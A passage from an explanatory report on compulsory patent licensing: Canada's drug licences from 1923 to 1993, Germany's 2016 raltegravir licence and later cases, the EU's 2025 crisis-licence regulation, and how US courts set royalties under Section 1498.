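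That month, New York City awarded New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum technology laboratory under a new funding model that includes revenue sharing (Custer, 2026, *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer*). The university is to invest another $255 million. The Bayh-Dole Act does not govern a city's money, so the city and the university could negotiate their own terms. If the laboratory's researchers also use federal grants, the Act will apply to the inventions those grants help produce.

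## Canada's licensing of drug patents from 1923 to 1993

American agencies have refused every march-in request, but Canada let generic companies sell copies of patented drugs to the general public for more than twenty years. Companies made very little use of the basic licensing rule from its introduction in 1923 until 1969. After that, Canada granted over four hundred licences, nearly all of them to import, according to a document archived by the Supreme Court of Canada (2005).

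### The 1923 rule

In 1923, following a British law of 1919, the Canadian Parliament let anyone apply for a licence to make a patented food or medicine. The Commissioner of Patents had to grant the licence "unless he sees good reason to the contrary". The commissioner also set the royalty, which was meant to keep the price as low as possible while giving the inventor "due reward for the research leading to the invention".

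Nobody applied for a licence before 1949. In *Regulating the Price of Prescription Drugs in Canada*, a study for a federal advisory council, Gorecki (1981) counted 49 applications by 1969. The commissioner granted 22 and refused four, and the applicants abandoned the other 23.

The main obstacle was that a licensee had to make the drug's active ingredient in Canada. According to *Patent Protection for Pharmaceutical Products* (Smith 1993), generic companies had neither the capacity nor the desire to do this. The Canadian market was too small to support most of the chemical plants they would have needed. Even the patent owners usually imported their ingredients and made only the tablets or capsules in Canada. The commissioner refused a licence to one applicant who seemed to want to do the same.

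Companies faced other obstacles too. A licence could take two and a half years to get, doctors were used to prescribing the original brand, and only Alberta let pharmacists substitute a cheaper one. But after Parliament began to allow licences to import in June 1969, companies filed 90 applications in 16 months, nearly twice as many as in the previous 46 years. Gorecki points out that the other obstacles had barely changed in that time, so the manufacturing requirement was probably the most important one.

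In 1960 a royal commission reported a general belief that the mere threat of compulsory licensing made patent owners grant licences voluntarily. In 1963 the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission, which investigated competition, found few such licences. It examined five antibiotics closely and concluded that no competitor had a truly voluntary licence for any of them. This is not surprising, because before 1969 owners had little reason to fear a power that their rivals could not use profitably.

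### An application after 1969

Three inquiries in the 1960s concluded that Canadian drug prices were too high. One recommended abolishing drug patents, and the other two recommended licences to import. Parliament chose the licences, which allowed a company to import a finished drug, or to import the ingredient and make the tablets in Canada.

Suppose a generic company wanted to sell its own version of Valium, the tranquillizer that Hoffmann-La Roche had patented. According to Gorecki, the procedure worked like this:

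1. The company sent the commissioner an application that identified the patents and its foreign supplier, described its experience with drugs, and proposed prices and a royalty.
2. The commissioner checked that the application was complete and sent it to Roche, which had two months to object, or three with permission.
3. The company had a month to reply, or two with permission.
4. The health minister received the papers and could comment, but usually didn't.
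5. The commissioner made a decision, normally without a hearing. The deadline was 18 months after Roche had received the application.
6. Either side could appeal to the Federal Court and then to the Supreme Court.

In a sample of successful applications, the process took 9.6 months on average. Under the rules as written, march-in takes about as long, excluding the hearing and any appeal. More importantly, Canada's system, unlike march-in, required the patent owner to show why the commissioner should refuse a licence.

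Patent owners argued that an applicant could not turn imported ingredients into effective tablets, that it had made false statements, or that their own prices were already reasonable. None of these arguments persuaded the commissioner, who wrote that the licences "amount almost to licences of right". By 1981 no appeal had overturned any of the commissioner's decisions, and a judge had remarked that many owners seemed to appeal without any considered view that they had a case.

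The commissioner was equally reluctant to attach conditions to licences. Roche wanted a Valium licensee to sell the drug only under its generic name and buy it only from the supplier named in the application, but Roche got neither restriction. The royalty was almost always 4 percent of the licensee's selling price, even when several patents covered the drug, so a company could work out the cost of a licence before applying. It still needed approval from the health department to sell the drug.

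From 1970 to 1978 the commissioner issued 227 licences, only 11 of which were solely for manufacturing. The total of 227 overstates the competition, because a company sometimes needed several licences for one drug. Counting each company once per drug, Gorecki found 142 licences for 47 prescription drugs. Valium, the related drug Librium and the diuretic Lasix had 11 licences each.

Companies had brought only 86 of the 142 to market by August 1979 and had since withdrawn 14 of those. Some companies may have applied mainly as insurance, because they feared Parliament would abolish the system.

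There seems to be no exact count of applications for compulsory drug licences up to 1993. Zischka, Ing and Chung say in *Watch Out! Compulsory Licensing Lurks Around Global Corners* that there were more than a thousand applications for compulsory licences on Canadian patents of all kinds before the 1990s, and that most succeeded. Most of the applications must have concerned medicines, because Canada's general licensing law attracted very few.

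### Why companies used this law and not others

The general law applied to every type of patent. An applicant had to wait three years after the patent was granted and then prove that the owner had abused it, for instance by failing to produce the invention in Canada on a commercial scale. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Compulsory licensing Canada* (2021) counts only 96 applications between 1935 and 1993. By January 1970, companies had made 53 of these applications, and the commissioner had granted 11. The Economic Council of Canada blamed the slow and uncertain process.

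The drug rule was much more predictable, but so was the 1923 version, which used almost the same words to direct the commissioner to grant licences. A near-automatic grant was useful only to a company that could make the product at a profit. After 1969 such a company could buy the ingredient abroad and make tablets from it without the patent owner's help. The rush of applications shows that companies were ready to do so. *Pharmaceutical Price Review in Canada* (Eastman, 1994) reports that two Canadian-owned generic manufacturers grew so quickly that by 1992 they sold more prescriptions than any other drug company in the country.

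Companies also needed customers. Provincial governments ran drug plans for groups such as older people and welfare recipients, and most provinces allowed pharmacists to substitute a cheaper brand. Ontario and Manitoba went further by paying pharmacists only the price of the cheapest listed version of a drug, whichever version they dispensed. Saskatchewan asked manufacturers to bid for the right to supply its best-selling drugs. Gorecki considered policies like these essential to the success of compulsory licensing, except perhaps in hospitals.

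In the United States, Xtandi also had an approved generic version and a large public buyer. But the march-in petitioners had to persuade an agency with wide discretion, and they could not know in advance what royalty a licensee would pay.

### What the Eastman Commission found

In 1984 the Canadian government appointed Harry Eastman, a Toronto economist, to examine the drug industry and look for a consensus on licensing. The *Report of the Commission of Inquiry on the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1985) is still the main source on what the system achieved.

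By 1983 the commissioner had licensed 70 drugs, but generic companies were selling only 32 of them. Their copies cost 51 percent as much as the original brands. Eastman estimated that compulsory licensing saved Canadian consumers and taxpayers C$211 million that year, when total sales of prescription-type drugs were about C$1.6 billion.

To get this figure, the commission first measured how Canadian and American prices differed for drugs without compulsory licences. It then calculated what pharmacies and hospitals would have paid for the 32 drugs if their prices had differed from American ones to the same extent, and subtracted what they had actually paid. Consumer and Corporate Affairs Canada's *U.S./Canada cost comparisons* (1986), a study issued jointly with the commission, also estimates the effect of licensing on 1983 costs by comparing spending on specific drugs in the two countries.

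Eastman called the C$211 million saving a precise figure, but most of it depends on what brand-name companies would have charged without competition. Generic companies sold C$46 million worth of the 32 drugs. The same quantity would have cost about C$90 million at brand-name prices, so buying generics saved about C$44 million. The remaining saving, roughly C$167 million, assumes that brand-name companies would have charged much more for their own versions.

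That assumption is plausible. Gorecki had found that manufacturers' prices often fell substantially when licensees entered the market, and that spending on a licensed drug was commonly half what it would otherwise have been. But the licences and the provincial policies together produced these reductions. Eastman's method would also count any savings the provinces obtained on these drugs in other ways. The C$211 million is therefore better evidence of large savings than of their exact size or cause.

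The brand-name companies lost little of the total market, since generic copies sold under licence made up only 3 percent of all drug sales. But for the 32 drugs, the generic share was 21 percent by value and about 34 percent by volume, so a company that depended on one of them could lose a lot of business even though the industry as a whole did well. Eastman found that drug companies' profits were still higher than those of most Canadian industries, and that employment in the industry had grown faster than in the United States between 1967 and 1982.

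The leading companies spent 4.5 percent of their Canadian sales on research and 21 percent on promotion. Eastman estimated that the companies operating in Canada spent about 10 percent of their worldwide sales on research. He doubted that licensing had much effect on their research, because they did little research in Canada and planned it according to expected worldwide profits. Gorecki had also found little or no effect on research.

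This is a good argument for a small country, but it does not show that the United States could do the same without affecting research, because American sales account for a much larger share of the profits that companies expect from a new drug.

Eastman recommended keeping the licences but giving each new drug four years without generic competition, starting when the health department approved it for sale. That might not have changed much. Gorecki's study included eight licensed drugs that had gone on sale since 1969, and their owners had sold them for an average of 4.4 years before the first licence.

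The commission also wanted licensees to pay about 14 percent of their sales into a royalty fund, which would have paid more to companies that did more research in Canada. For C$5 million in generic sales of its drugs, a patent owner would have received about C$329,000 if it did no research in Canada and about C$1.15 million if it spent 10 percent of its Canadian sales on research there. Eastman estimated that the royalties would have added between C$27 million and C$31 million to Canada's drug costs in 1983, a small part of the estimated savings.

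### Bill C-22 and Bill C-91

Parliament went much further than Eastman had recommended. Bill C-22 became law in late 1987, after the Senate delayed it for several months. It gave newly approved drugs ten years of protection from licences to import and seven years from licences to manufacture. Older drugs that did not yet face generic competition got seven or eight years of protection from import licences. If a company had invented and developed a drug in Canada, nobody could get a licence to import it at all.

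Ten years from approval was close to full protection, because a new drug was often approved many years after its owner had applied for a patent. Eastman later noted that the ten years roughly matched the time left on the first patent. The seven-year period for manufacturing was of limited use to most generic companies because they relied on imported ingredients.

Bill C-91 ended the system in February 1993. No one could obtain a new licence for a medicine, and licences granted after December 20, 1991 lapsed. Earlier licences remained valid, subject to the waiting periods in Bill C-22. But generic companies gained the right to develop and test copies before a patent expired, so they could be ready to sell them afterwards.

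In *Multinational Pharmaceutical Companies Shortchange Canada in Research and Development Investments*, Lee, Mahl and colleagues attribute the 1987 change to pressure from the United States, which began after Canada committed to free trade talks in 1985. That pressure was probably important, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Brand-name companies had lobbied against the licences throughout the 1970s, and the responsible minister had called for changes in 1983 to help the industry grow. The resulting trade agreement also did not at first cover intellectual property, so it did not oblige Canada to pass Bill C-22.

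Treaties were a stronger reason for the second bill. The draft of TRIPS that became public in December 1991 would have barred Canada from treating drug patents worse than other patents, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) copied many of its terms. Smith (2000) reports in *Patent Protection for Pharmaceutical Products in Canada* that people generally accepted that Canada's system was incompatible with the draft.

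Even so, Canada acted before it had to. Bill C-91 became law in 1993, the year before countries adopted the final TRIPS agreement. Both treaties also allow compulsory licences under certain conditions, as Smith acknowledges. They therefore ruled out a near-automatic system for drugs alone, but they did not require Canada to stop licensing medicines altogether.

In return, the association of brand-name companies promised that its members would raise their research spending in Canada from less than 5 percent of sales to 8 percent by the end of 1991 and 10 percent by the end of 1996. The promise was not legally enforceable, and critics of Bill C-22 doubted that the companies would keep it.

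### Prices under the review board

Provincial governments warned that the first bill would make drugs more expensive, so Parliament also created the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board. Its job was to keep patent owners from charging "excessive" prices for patented medicines. *Historical Institutionalism and the Politics of a Knowledge Economy* (Dietrich, 2017) describes the board as a counterweight to Canada's commitments on patents.

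Under the board's guidelines, an existing drug's price could not rise faster than inflation. A new drug that offered a major improvement could cost no more than the most expensive comparable drug in Canada or the median price in seven other countries, whichever was higher. Other new drugs could not cost more than existing treatments. If a company refused to lower an excessive price, the board could hold a hearing, order a reduction and recover the excess revenue.

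At first this worked well for existing drugs. Their prices rose by an average of 2.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1992, though the guidelines would have allowed 4.2 percent. These figures come from Eastman, who was by then at the board, but he also cites American government auditors, who found in 1992 that a selection of 121 common drugs cost 32 percent more in the United States than in Canada.

The board had less success with new drugs. Drugs introduced in 1990 and 1991 that offered only modest improvements cost an average of 20 percent more than the international median. New drugs were also an important reason costs rose. One insurer estimated that 43 percent of the increase in its cost per claim between 1987 and 1991 came from doctors prescribing newer medicines in place of older ones.

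From 1975 to 1982, Canada's drug prices, adjusted for national income, were among the lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Lee and colleagues say that Canada's prices later became the fourth highest. This rise fits their argument that ending compulsory licensing raised costs, but other changes over the same decades may also have contributed.

They also say that average drug prices rose by 296 percent between 1985 and 2000, but that figure probably measures spending, which also rises when people take more medicines or newer ones. Their source is a report on drug expenditure, and they compare the increase with the growth in total health spending.

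Price review was a poor substitute for generic competition. The board could stop a company from raising its price too quickly, but licensed copies had sold for about half the price of the original. In June 1992, as Parliament prepared to consider the second bill, the generic manufacturers' association, which had an interest in a high figure, claimed that generic drugs were saving the health system about C$1 billion a year, according to The Pharma Letter's *Canada Moves on Compulsory Licensing* (1992).

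### The research promise

The brand-name companies kept their promise at first. Their research spending reached 9.6 percent of sales in 1991 and peaked at 12.9 percent in 1997, when a parliamentary committee reviewed the second bill. It stayed above 10 percent until 2002 and then declined. By 2019 it had fallen to 3.9 percent, according to the price review board, lower than the level Eastman had reported under compulsory licensing. Lee and colleagues estimate the shortfall between 2010 and 2020 at more than C$7 billion.

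The industry association, now called Innovative Medicines Canada, says the board uses an outdated definition of research, taken from tax rules of 1987. It prefers a broader definition, and said that drug companies spent C$2.2 billion on research in 2019. But that figure was the top of Statistics Canada's range for the entire industry, including generic companies. The range for the association's own members was C$0.9 billion to C$1.4 billion. Judging from the board's figures, that would be roughly 5 to 8 percent of their sales, less than the promised 10 percent.

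In a comment on the article, Bill Dempster pointed out that the association's 1993 letter had made its investment plans conditional on no substantial change in the business and regulatory environment. He argued that public drug plans had since negotiated large rebates, cutting prices by around 35 percent or more. If so, Canada's official prices overstate what it pays, and the companies have some excuse for investing less. But under the letter's terms the government had secured little, since it gave up the licences permanently in return for a conditional promise.

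Stronger patents may have caused the increase in research after 1987. But the companies later cut their research while the stronger patents remained in place, which suggests that patents alone were not enough to keep research in Canada. Lee and colleagues also compared OECD countries and found no correlation between stronger patent protection and research spending.

In March 2020 Canada again authorized compulsory licences, this time temporarily, to address shortages of drugs and medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic (O'Neill 2020, *Canada authorises compulsory licences for COVID-19 shortfalls*). Unlike the 1969 law, the new power did not give generic companies a lasting way to compete on price.

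## Germany's 2016 licence for the HIV drug raltegravir

Canada's commissioner had to grant a licence unless there was a good reason to refuse, but in Germany an applicant has to show that the public needs an exception to the patent owner's right to decide who may use an invention. In the published cases, only the American drug maker Merck has won such a licence from the Federal Patent Court and kept it on appeal. Merck used it to keep selling its own HIV drug, Isentress, after the Japanese company Shionogi sued it for patent infringement.

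### Two ways to override a German patent

Under Section 24 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Patent Act* (1980), a private applicant can get a compulsory licence only if it has tried for a reasonable time, without success, to get the owner's permission on reasonable commercial terms, and the public interest calls for the licence. The Federal Patent Court, some of whose judges are scientists, decides each case individually and can attach conditions to a licence. For semiconductor patents, the court can grant a public-interest licence only to end anti-competitive practices that a court or agency has already found.

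A full case can take years, so Section 85 lets the court give interim permission if the public interest urgently requires it.

Section 13, which covers government use, does not require anyone to apply or negotiate. The federal government can order the use of a patent for public welfare, and a senior federal authority can order it for national security. The owner can challenge an order in the Federal Administrative Court and dispute the payment in the ordinary courts. Unlike Section 1498 in the United States, Section 13 requires the government to tell the registered owner about a public welfare order before the use begins.

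Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), explained the difference between Sections 24 and 13 in *Raltegravir* (2017), its judgment in the Merck case. Under Section 24, a private company enforces the public interest, whereas under Section 13 the government does so itself. The company usually has a commercial motive, but the court does not ask whether the company needs the licence for its own sake.

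### How Merck came to need a licence

Merck and Shionogi were both developing integrase inhibitors, drugs that block an enzyme HIV needs in order to multiply. Shionogi applied for its European patent in August 2002, and a Merck subsidiary applied for its own two months later. Merck got its patent in 2006 and Shionogi got its in 2012, according to the law firm Bardehle Pagenberg's *German Federal Court Of Justice Confirms The Compulsory License* (2018). By then Merck had been selling raltegravir in Germany, under the brand name Isentress, for about four years. Raltegravir arguably fell within Shionogi's patent, and Merck's own patent was no defence, because a patent does not entitle its owner to make the invention.

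In June 2014 Shionogi wrote to Merck's Japanese subsidiary about the Japanese version of the patent and said it was open to licensing it. The talks lasted just over a year. Shionogi twice proposed a lump sum for past sales plus a percentage of future sales. In October 2014 Merck offered a single payment, reportedly US$10 million for a worldwide licence, and never raised the offer.

Isentress earned about $1.5 billion a year worldwide. Shionogi later told the Patent Court (Bundespatentgericht) that a 10 percent royalty would be reasonable. At that rate, Merck's offer would have covered less than a month of sales. Shionogi called it a "zero offer", according to the court's judgment, *Isentress* (2016).

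In August 2015 Shionogi sued in Düsseldorf to stop the sales. Merck applied for a compulsory licence on January 5, 2016, and asked for interim permission on June 7, with the Düsseldorf hearing due in September. The Patent Court commissioned a report from a medical expert and gave permission on August 31. It had never before granted a licence in interim proceedings, as the patent blog IPKat noted.

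The permission covered the four forms of Isentress already on sale, which were a standard tablet, two chewable tablets and granules. The court refused to include future versions. It also required Merck to provide security of €6.5 million, and left the licence fee to be decided in the main proceedings.

Meanwhile, Merck was trying to have Shionogi's patent revoked. The European Patent Office had upheld a narrower version in March 2015, and Merck had appealed. The Düsseldorf court suspended the infringement case until the office decided that appeal. In 2016 the English High Court held that the patent was invalid in Britain.

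The Federal Court of Justice confirmed the interim licence on July 11, 2017. On October 11, the European Patent Office revoked the patent because Shionogi had narrowed its chemical formula in a way that the original application did not support. That ended the licence, although Merck still had to pay 4 percent of its net German sales of Isentress for the period in which it had used the licence. In December, the Düsseldorf court dismissed Shionogi's suit, according to UNCTAD.

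The licence had therefore lasted about 13 months. It protected patients taking Merck's drug from the effects of a patent that turned out to be invalid. The German judges could not have relied on its invalidity, because they must assume in licence proceedings that the patent is valid.

### How low and how late an offer may be

Until 1998, an applicant only had to declare that it was willing to pay a reasonable fee, and it could do so during the case. The law now requires a real attempt to get a licence. The Federal Court of Justice held that the applicant can complete this attempt after filing its claim, as long as it does so by the end of the hearing. But an applicant that first agrees to pay at the last minute will fail, because it must have negotiated for some time. How long depends on the case, and Merck's year of negotiation was enough.

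The size of Merck's offer was a harder issue. Shionogi argued that Merck should have assumed the patent was valid when making its offer, since the court would have to assume so. Both courts disagreed, because a company negotiating an ordinary licence would consider the risk of paying for a patent that was later found invalid. Shionogi had also wanted Merck to withdraw its challenges to the patent as part of the deal. This gave Merck a good reason to offer less, because it would have lost its chance of paying nothing.

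The Patent Court looked for signs of sham negotiations. An applicant would fail if it was only stalling, or if it had wanted a compulsory licence from the start in the hope of getting a discount. Merck showed that the US patent office had repeatedly rejected Shionogi's parallel application, and produced evidence that it had developed raltegravir independently. The court accepted that Merck's doubts about the patent were genuine.

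Merck also had to accept whatever fee the court set. The Federal Court of Justice said that an applicant must lose if it wants a licence only below a certain fee and the court thinks that fee is too low. Merck had announced that it would ask for a cap on the fee in the main proceedings, but it told the judges that it would still take the licence if the court set a higher fee.

The courts were lenient in judging Merck's offer. Merck did not change its offer in a year of talks, and the Federal Court of Justice suggested that its efforts only just met the requirement. The low offer did not get Merck a low fee, because the court normally sets the fee as if the patent were secure, but Merck did gain time to challenge the patent. A company with no serious argument against a patent could not safely negotiate this way.

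### Why a minority of patients was enough

Most of the about 85,000 people living with HIV in Germany could probably have managed without raltegravir. Doctors could choose from more than 30 approved HIV medicines, including two other integrase inhibitors. Shionogi had a stake in a company that sold one of these inhibitors, dolutegravir, and argued that it was better than raltegravir.

The Patent Court accepted that no drug was generally preferable and that not every patient needed raltegravir. It relied on the medical expert's evidence about particular groups:

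| Patients | Why the loss of raltegravir would matter |
|---|---|
| Infants and children under 12 | It was the only integrase inhibitor available for the youngest infants, and the main alternative could damage the liver. The virus multiplies quickly in children, leaving little time to try other drugs. |
| Pregnant women | It reduces the amount of virus quickly, which lowers the risk of infecting the baby. |
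| People who may just have been infected, such as a nurse pricked by a used needle | It was the only drug of its kind that German guidance recommended for preventive treatment. |
| Patients already taking it | Any change of drug could cause side effects or fail, and some patients might then be unable to go back. |
| Long-treated patients with resistant virus | It had saved them after other drugs stopped working. They could now try dolutegravir, but a change was especially risky. |

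Shionogi replied that if a few patients did depend on raltegravir, that concerned only them and not the public. But the Federal Court of Justice held that a public interest can exist even if only a relatively small group is affected, particularly if losing the drug would put that group in great danger.

The patients already taking raltegravir were important to the court's reasoning. The court accepted that the risk to any one of them might not be very high. But nobody could predict which patients would do badly on another drug, so a ban would have exposed all of them to a risk of serious illness or death. Raltegravir had also been on the market for years before Shionogi got its patent, so these patients wanted to continue an established treatment. The court thought this was a stronger claim than wanting access to a new treatment whose benefits were still uncertain.

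Shionogi, by contrast, stood to lose only money, and a fee could compensate it. It might have sold more of its own drugs without Isentress on the market, but it had been willing to license Merck.

Shionogi then asked the court to limit the licence to children, pregnant women and patients with no alternative. The court refused, so the licence covered every HIV patient in Germany even though it was justified by the needs of a minority. The court reasoned that a narrower licence would have required doctors to predict how each patient would respond to other drugs. Merck and Shionogi would have ended up arguing about individual prescriptions in later infringement cases, and doctors might have worried about being sued if they misjudged a patient.

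The court was less convincing on urgency. Shionogi pointed out that the Düsseldorf case was suspended, so no court was about to stop the sales. The judges answered that Merck would face severe penalties if it continued selling and later lost, and that it could reasonably want a secure legal basis. But this explains why Merck needed a quick decision, and the court had said that the applicant's own interest generally does not count. The judges' reasoning is easier to defend if Merck might have withdrawn the drug to avoid the penalties, but they did not say that this was likely.

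Merck had also waited about five months after its main application before asking for interim permission. The court thought Merck could probably have acted much sooner, but a company's delay is weak evidence of how badly patients need a drug.

### What the licence did not do

No generic company entered the market because of this case, and there is no sign that it lowered any price. The Patent Court gave permission for one named product, which Merck was already selling. Merck had the factories, regulatory approval and know-how, and lacked only legal permission.

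The closest American case is CellPro's march-in petition, in which a company also sought a licence to keep selling its own product. NIH refused the petition partly because patients could still get the device. In Germany, only Merck sold raltegravir, and the court did not think other HIV drugs were good enough substitutes for every patient.

A company that wanted to sell a cheap copy would have a harder case. If Brook applied for a German licence on the lead filter, for example, the public could already buy the same product from Larkfield, only at a higher price. Section 24 does not rule out price as a reason for a licence, but the raltegravir judgment would help Brook little because it concerned the loss of a treatment.

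The patent law firm Meissner Bolte read the judgment more broadly, suggesting in *Milestones* (2017) that a licence could be available for any technology if the alternatives had serious disadvantages for third parties, such as interference with their right to information or to practise a profession. This is possible, since Section 24 applies to inventions of every kind. But the firm bases its argument on the German constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, which the judges did not discuss. They relied on the danger to patients, and few other products could meet that standard so clearly.

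### Polyferon and Praluent

The Patent Court had granted one earlier licence, in 1991, for Polyferon, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The Federal Court of Justice overturned it in December 1995 because patients had another suitable drug. That judgment set the test that the courts later applied to Isentress. A licence may be justified if a medicine treats a serious disease and works in ways that other medicines do not, or avoids side effects that they cause, but normally not if an essentially equivalent medicine is available.

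The next applicant after Merck was the French company Sanofi, which sold the cholesterol drug Praluent. Taylor Wessing's *No compulsory licence for Sanofi's Praluent in Germany* (2019) describes its active ingredient, alirocumab, as an antibody that lowers blood cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. The American company Amgen held a patent on antibodies of this type and sold a rival drug, Repatha. Like Merck, Sanofi applied for a licence after the patent owner sued it.

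Sanofi failed on both conditions. In *Praluent* (2018), the Bundespatentgericht held that an offer made shortly before filing for a licence is not normally enough. Amgen had repeatedly spoken out against granting licences, but Sanofi still had to try to negotiate one. In *Alirocumab* (2019), decided on June 4, the Bundesgerichtshof upheld the refusal of a compulsory licence. It said that an applicant can usually stop negotiating if the owner flatly refuses permission, but that a general reluctance to license is not a flat refusal.

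The judges excused Merck's delay in going to court because it did not affect what patients needed. Sanofi, by contrast, was slow to start negotiating, which the law makes a condition of the licence.

According to Legal Patent, a German law firm's website, Sanofi also failed to show a public interest, because doctors could prescribe equivalent medicines. Richter's *Amgen prevails against Sanofi in licence dispute* (2019) reported that the Düsseldorf court ruled for Amgen in the infringement case a month later. Simmons & Simmons' *Recent German case-law on compulsory licences and use-up periods* describes Praluent as the only published case after Isentress.

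All three cases depended largely on whether patients had a good alternative, but three cases are too few to predict the next one with much confidence. The Patent Court also noted that HIV was a far more serious threat than the conditions in earlier German cases, which included rheumatoid arthritis and a need for appetite suppressants.

### The pandemic power of 2020

A year of negotiations would have been too slow in a pandemic. In March 2020 Germany amended its Infection Protection Act so that, during an epidemic of national significance, the health ministry could order the use of patented inventions under Section 13 of the Patent Act. The power covered medicines, medical devices, protective equipment and disinfectants, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *Update on patent related measures in Germany in view of corona pandemic* (2020).

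The amendment's main change was to let a single ministry issue a public welfare order under Section 13, which normally comes from the federal government as a whole. Germany does not appear to have issued any such order during the pandemic, so there is no evidence of how much faster the new procedure would have been.

An order would also have applied only in Germany. If one company made a vaccine's ingredients in Belgium and another filled the vials in Germany, they might have needed permission in both countries and in each country where they sold the vaccine.

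### The European Union's crisis licence

The European Union adopted its regulation on Union-wide crisis licences on December 16, 2025, to deal with this problem. The regulation came into force on January 19, 2026.

A licence is possible only after the EU has declared a public health emergency, an emergency framework for medical supplies, or an emergency in the internal market. The product must be indispensable for dealing with the crisis or its effects. The licence can cover published patent applications as well as granted patents, whereas German courts can license an invention under Section 24 only after the patent office has granted the patent. This could be useful in a pandemic, when patents on the newest inventions may still be pending.

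The European Commission first publishes a notice that names the product in short supply and invites comments from patent owners and possible licensees. An advisory body, normally the one already dealing with the emergency, then gives an opinion, which the Commission does not have to follow. If the Commission still wants to grant a licence, it sends the proposed terms to the owner and the possible licensees for comment. A committee of national representatives must also consider the decision, though in urgent cases the licence can take effect immediately. The owner and a manufacturer can agree on their own licence at any stage.

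The licence sets a maximum quantity and ends automatically when the emergency ends. The licensee must label the products and may not export them. The Commission can fine a large company up to €300,000 for breaking these rules and add daily penalties if the breach continues. The licence is therefore much narrower than Merck's, which had no quantity limit and did not depend on a declared emergency.

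Article 2 of the final text, which is binding, repeats the preamble's point that owners need not disclose trade secrets. This largely answers the question ECTA raised. The owner may share its know-how voluntarily, but the Commission can only choose a licensee able to use the invention quickly. Merck would have easily met that requirement with Isentress, but a company that had never made a complicated vaccine might not be able to meet it for one.

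Defence products are the only goods that the regulation excludes by name. When negotiators reached a provisional deal, the Council, which represents the member governments, said in a statement on Press Club that the regulation would not cover gas or chips either. The final text excludes them less directly, because its list of emergencies does not include a gas or chip shortage and, according to its preamble, a licence should not cover products that the relevant emergency law excludes.

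The exclusion of chips may not be permanent, because the Commission must review the list of emergencies by the end of 2027, with particular attention to semiconductors for medical equipment, and can then propose changes.

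## How the payment to the patent owner is set

TRIPS requires "adequate" payment when a state overrides a patent, but leaves the amount to each country. Authorities in Canada and Germany settled on 4 percent of the licensee's sales, while American judges have awarded royalties from 1 percent of the cost of a spacecraft to 10 percent of the price of a pair of glasses. The percentages mean little on their own, because 1 percent of the cost of a whole spacecraft can be far more than 10 percent of the cost of the part that uses the invention.

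### How American judges imagine a bargain

Section 1498 gives the owner "reasonable and entire compensation" but no formula. Congress added the words "and entire" in 1918, in the amendment that stopped owners from suing contractors. A trial judge later took them to mean that the government could owe as much as a private infringer, including double damages. The Court of Claims rejected that reading in *Leesona Corp. v. United States* (1979). The government has a legal right to use any patent, so a court has no reason to punish it for doing so. The government owes only what the Fifth Amendment requires when it takes property, which is "what the owner has lost, not what the taker has gained".

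In practice, judges nearly always award a royalty. If the owner has already licensed the patent at an established rate, judges usually adopt that rate. Otherwise they imagine a negotiation, on the day the infringement began, between an owner willing to license and a buyer willing to pay. They assume both sides know what happened later, such as how many units the government bought. In *Hughes Aircraft Co. v. United States* (1994), the Court of Federal Claims acknowledged that this method is rough, quoting an earlier judge's remark that it approximates "that which is really incalculable".

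Hughes had sued in 1973 over a system for keeping a spinning satellite pointed correctly. The government had used the system in 81 spacecraft, which cost $3.577 billion in total. Hughes had offered the patent to two American competitors for 3 percent of a satellite's price. It had also told a German company that it normally charged 2 percent for this patent and a related one together on scientific and experimental spacecraft. The judge worked out from these offers that this patent alone would have cost at most 1.2 percent. Hughes asked for 15 percent, but the judge chose 1 percent because no company had accepted Hughes's terms and the government conceded that 1 percent was reasonable.

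The rate was low partly because the judge applied it to the cost of the whole spacecraft, including the instruments on board, although the control system was a minor part of that cost. He also noted that the government had received a non-exclusive licence without any of Hughes's know-how. The Federal Circuit upheld the 1 percent rate in *Hughes Aircraft Company v. United States* (1996).

Leesona got a much higher rate for its rechargeable batteries. The Marine Corps had sent Leesona a contract, withdrawn it after the company signed, and bought the batteries from a cheaper manufacturer, Eagle Picher. The government proposed a royalty of 1.5 percent on the batteries alone, about $12,000. The court set the royalty at 10 percent and also applied it to the unpatented spare parts in the first order, because nobody would have bought them without the patented battery. The rate was higher than in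 Leesona's existing licences because the company had never let anyone else make the batteries in the United States and had planned to build a business on them.

Gargoyles, which made wraparound glasses, sued the United States over protective glasses that the Army bought from American Optical. The government suggested a royalty of between 3.25 and 5 percent. The Court of Federal Claims set it at 10 percent in *Gargoyles, Inc. v. United States*, largely because Gargoyles depended on the patent and had never licensed it, and because the Army's orders had made American Optical a stronger competitor. The Federal Circuit upheld this rate in *Gargoyles Inc v. United States* (1997).

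An owner that refuses to license can therefore receive a higher royalty than one that offers licences widely. That makes sense if the payment is meant to compensate for the owner's loss, but it also rewards the refusals that lead governments to override patents.

Some royalties are a fixed amount per use rather than a percentage. SecurityPoint has a patent on moving security trays around airport checkpoints on carts. It offered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) a licence in return for the exclusive right to advertise on the trays, but the agency refused, according to Crowell & Moring's *Pay $100 Million Before Boarding* (2021). In court, SecurityPoint asked for 8 cents a passenger and the government proposed a lump sum of about $12.6 million, according to Covington's *Record Award Shows Claims Court's Rising Role in IP Matters* (2021). The judge chose 2 cents a passenger. Sheppard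 Mullin, the company's law firm, put the final judgment at $170.6 million with interest.

| Case | Royalty rate | Base | Amount | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes | 1% | 81 spacecraft costing $3.577 billion | About $36 million before interest | 26 years from suit to payment |
| Leesona | 10% | $2.67 million of batteries and parts | $266,712 before interest | Nearly 10 years from the infringing contract to the ruling |
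| Gargoyles | 10% | 442,357 pairs of glasses at an average of $12.74 | Roughly $560,000 before interest | 9 years from suit to appeal ruling |
| SecurityPoint | 2 cents a passenger | Passengers screened with the patented method | $170.6 million with interest | 14 years from suit to final judgment |

### Savings, lost profits and interest

The trial judge in the Leesona case had awarded about $3.5 million by doubling the royalty and adding the company's lost profits, the government's savings, some legal fees and interest. The Court of Claims kept only a royalty and interest. A royalty already includes some profit for the owner, so adding lost profits would have paid Leesona twice.

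The court did use the savings to check its royalty. Eagle Picher's price for the first order was about $590,000 below Leesona's bid. The government would not have paid more than that for a licence, since it could have bought from Leesona instead. The court attributed about half of the saving, or about $295,000, to Leesona having paid for the research when Eagle Picher had not. That was close enough to the $266,712 royalty to reassure the judges.

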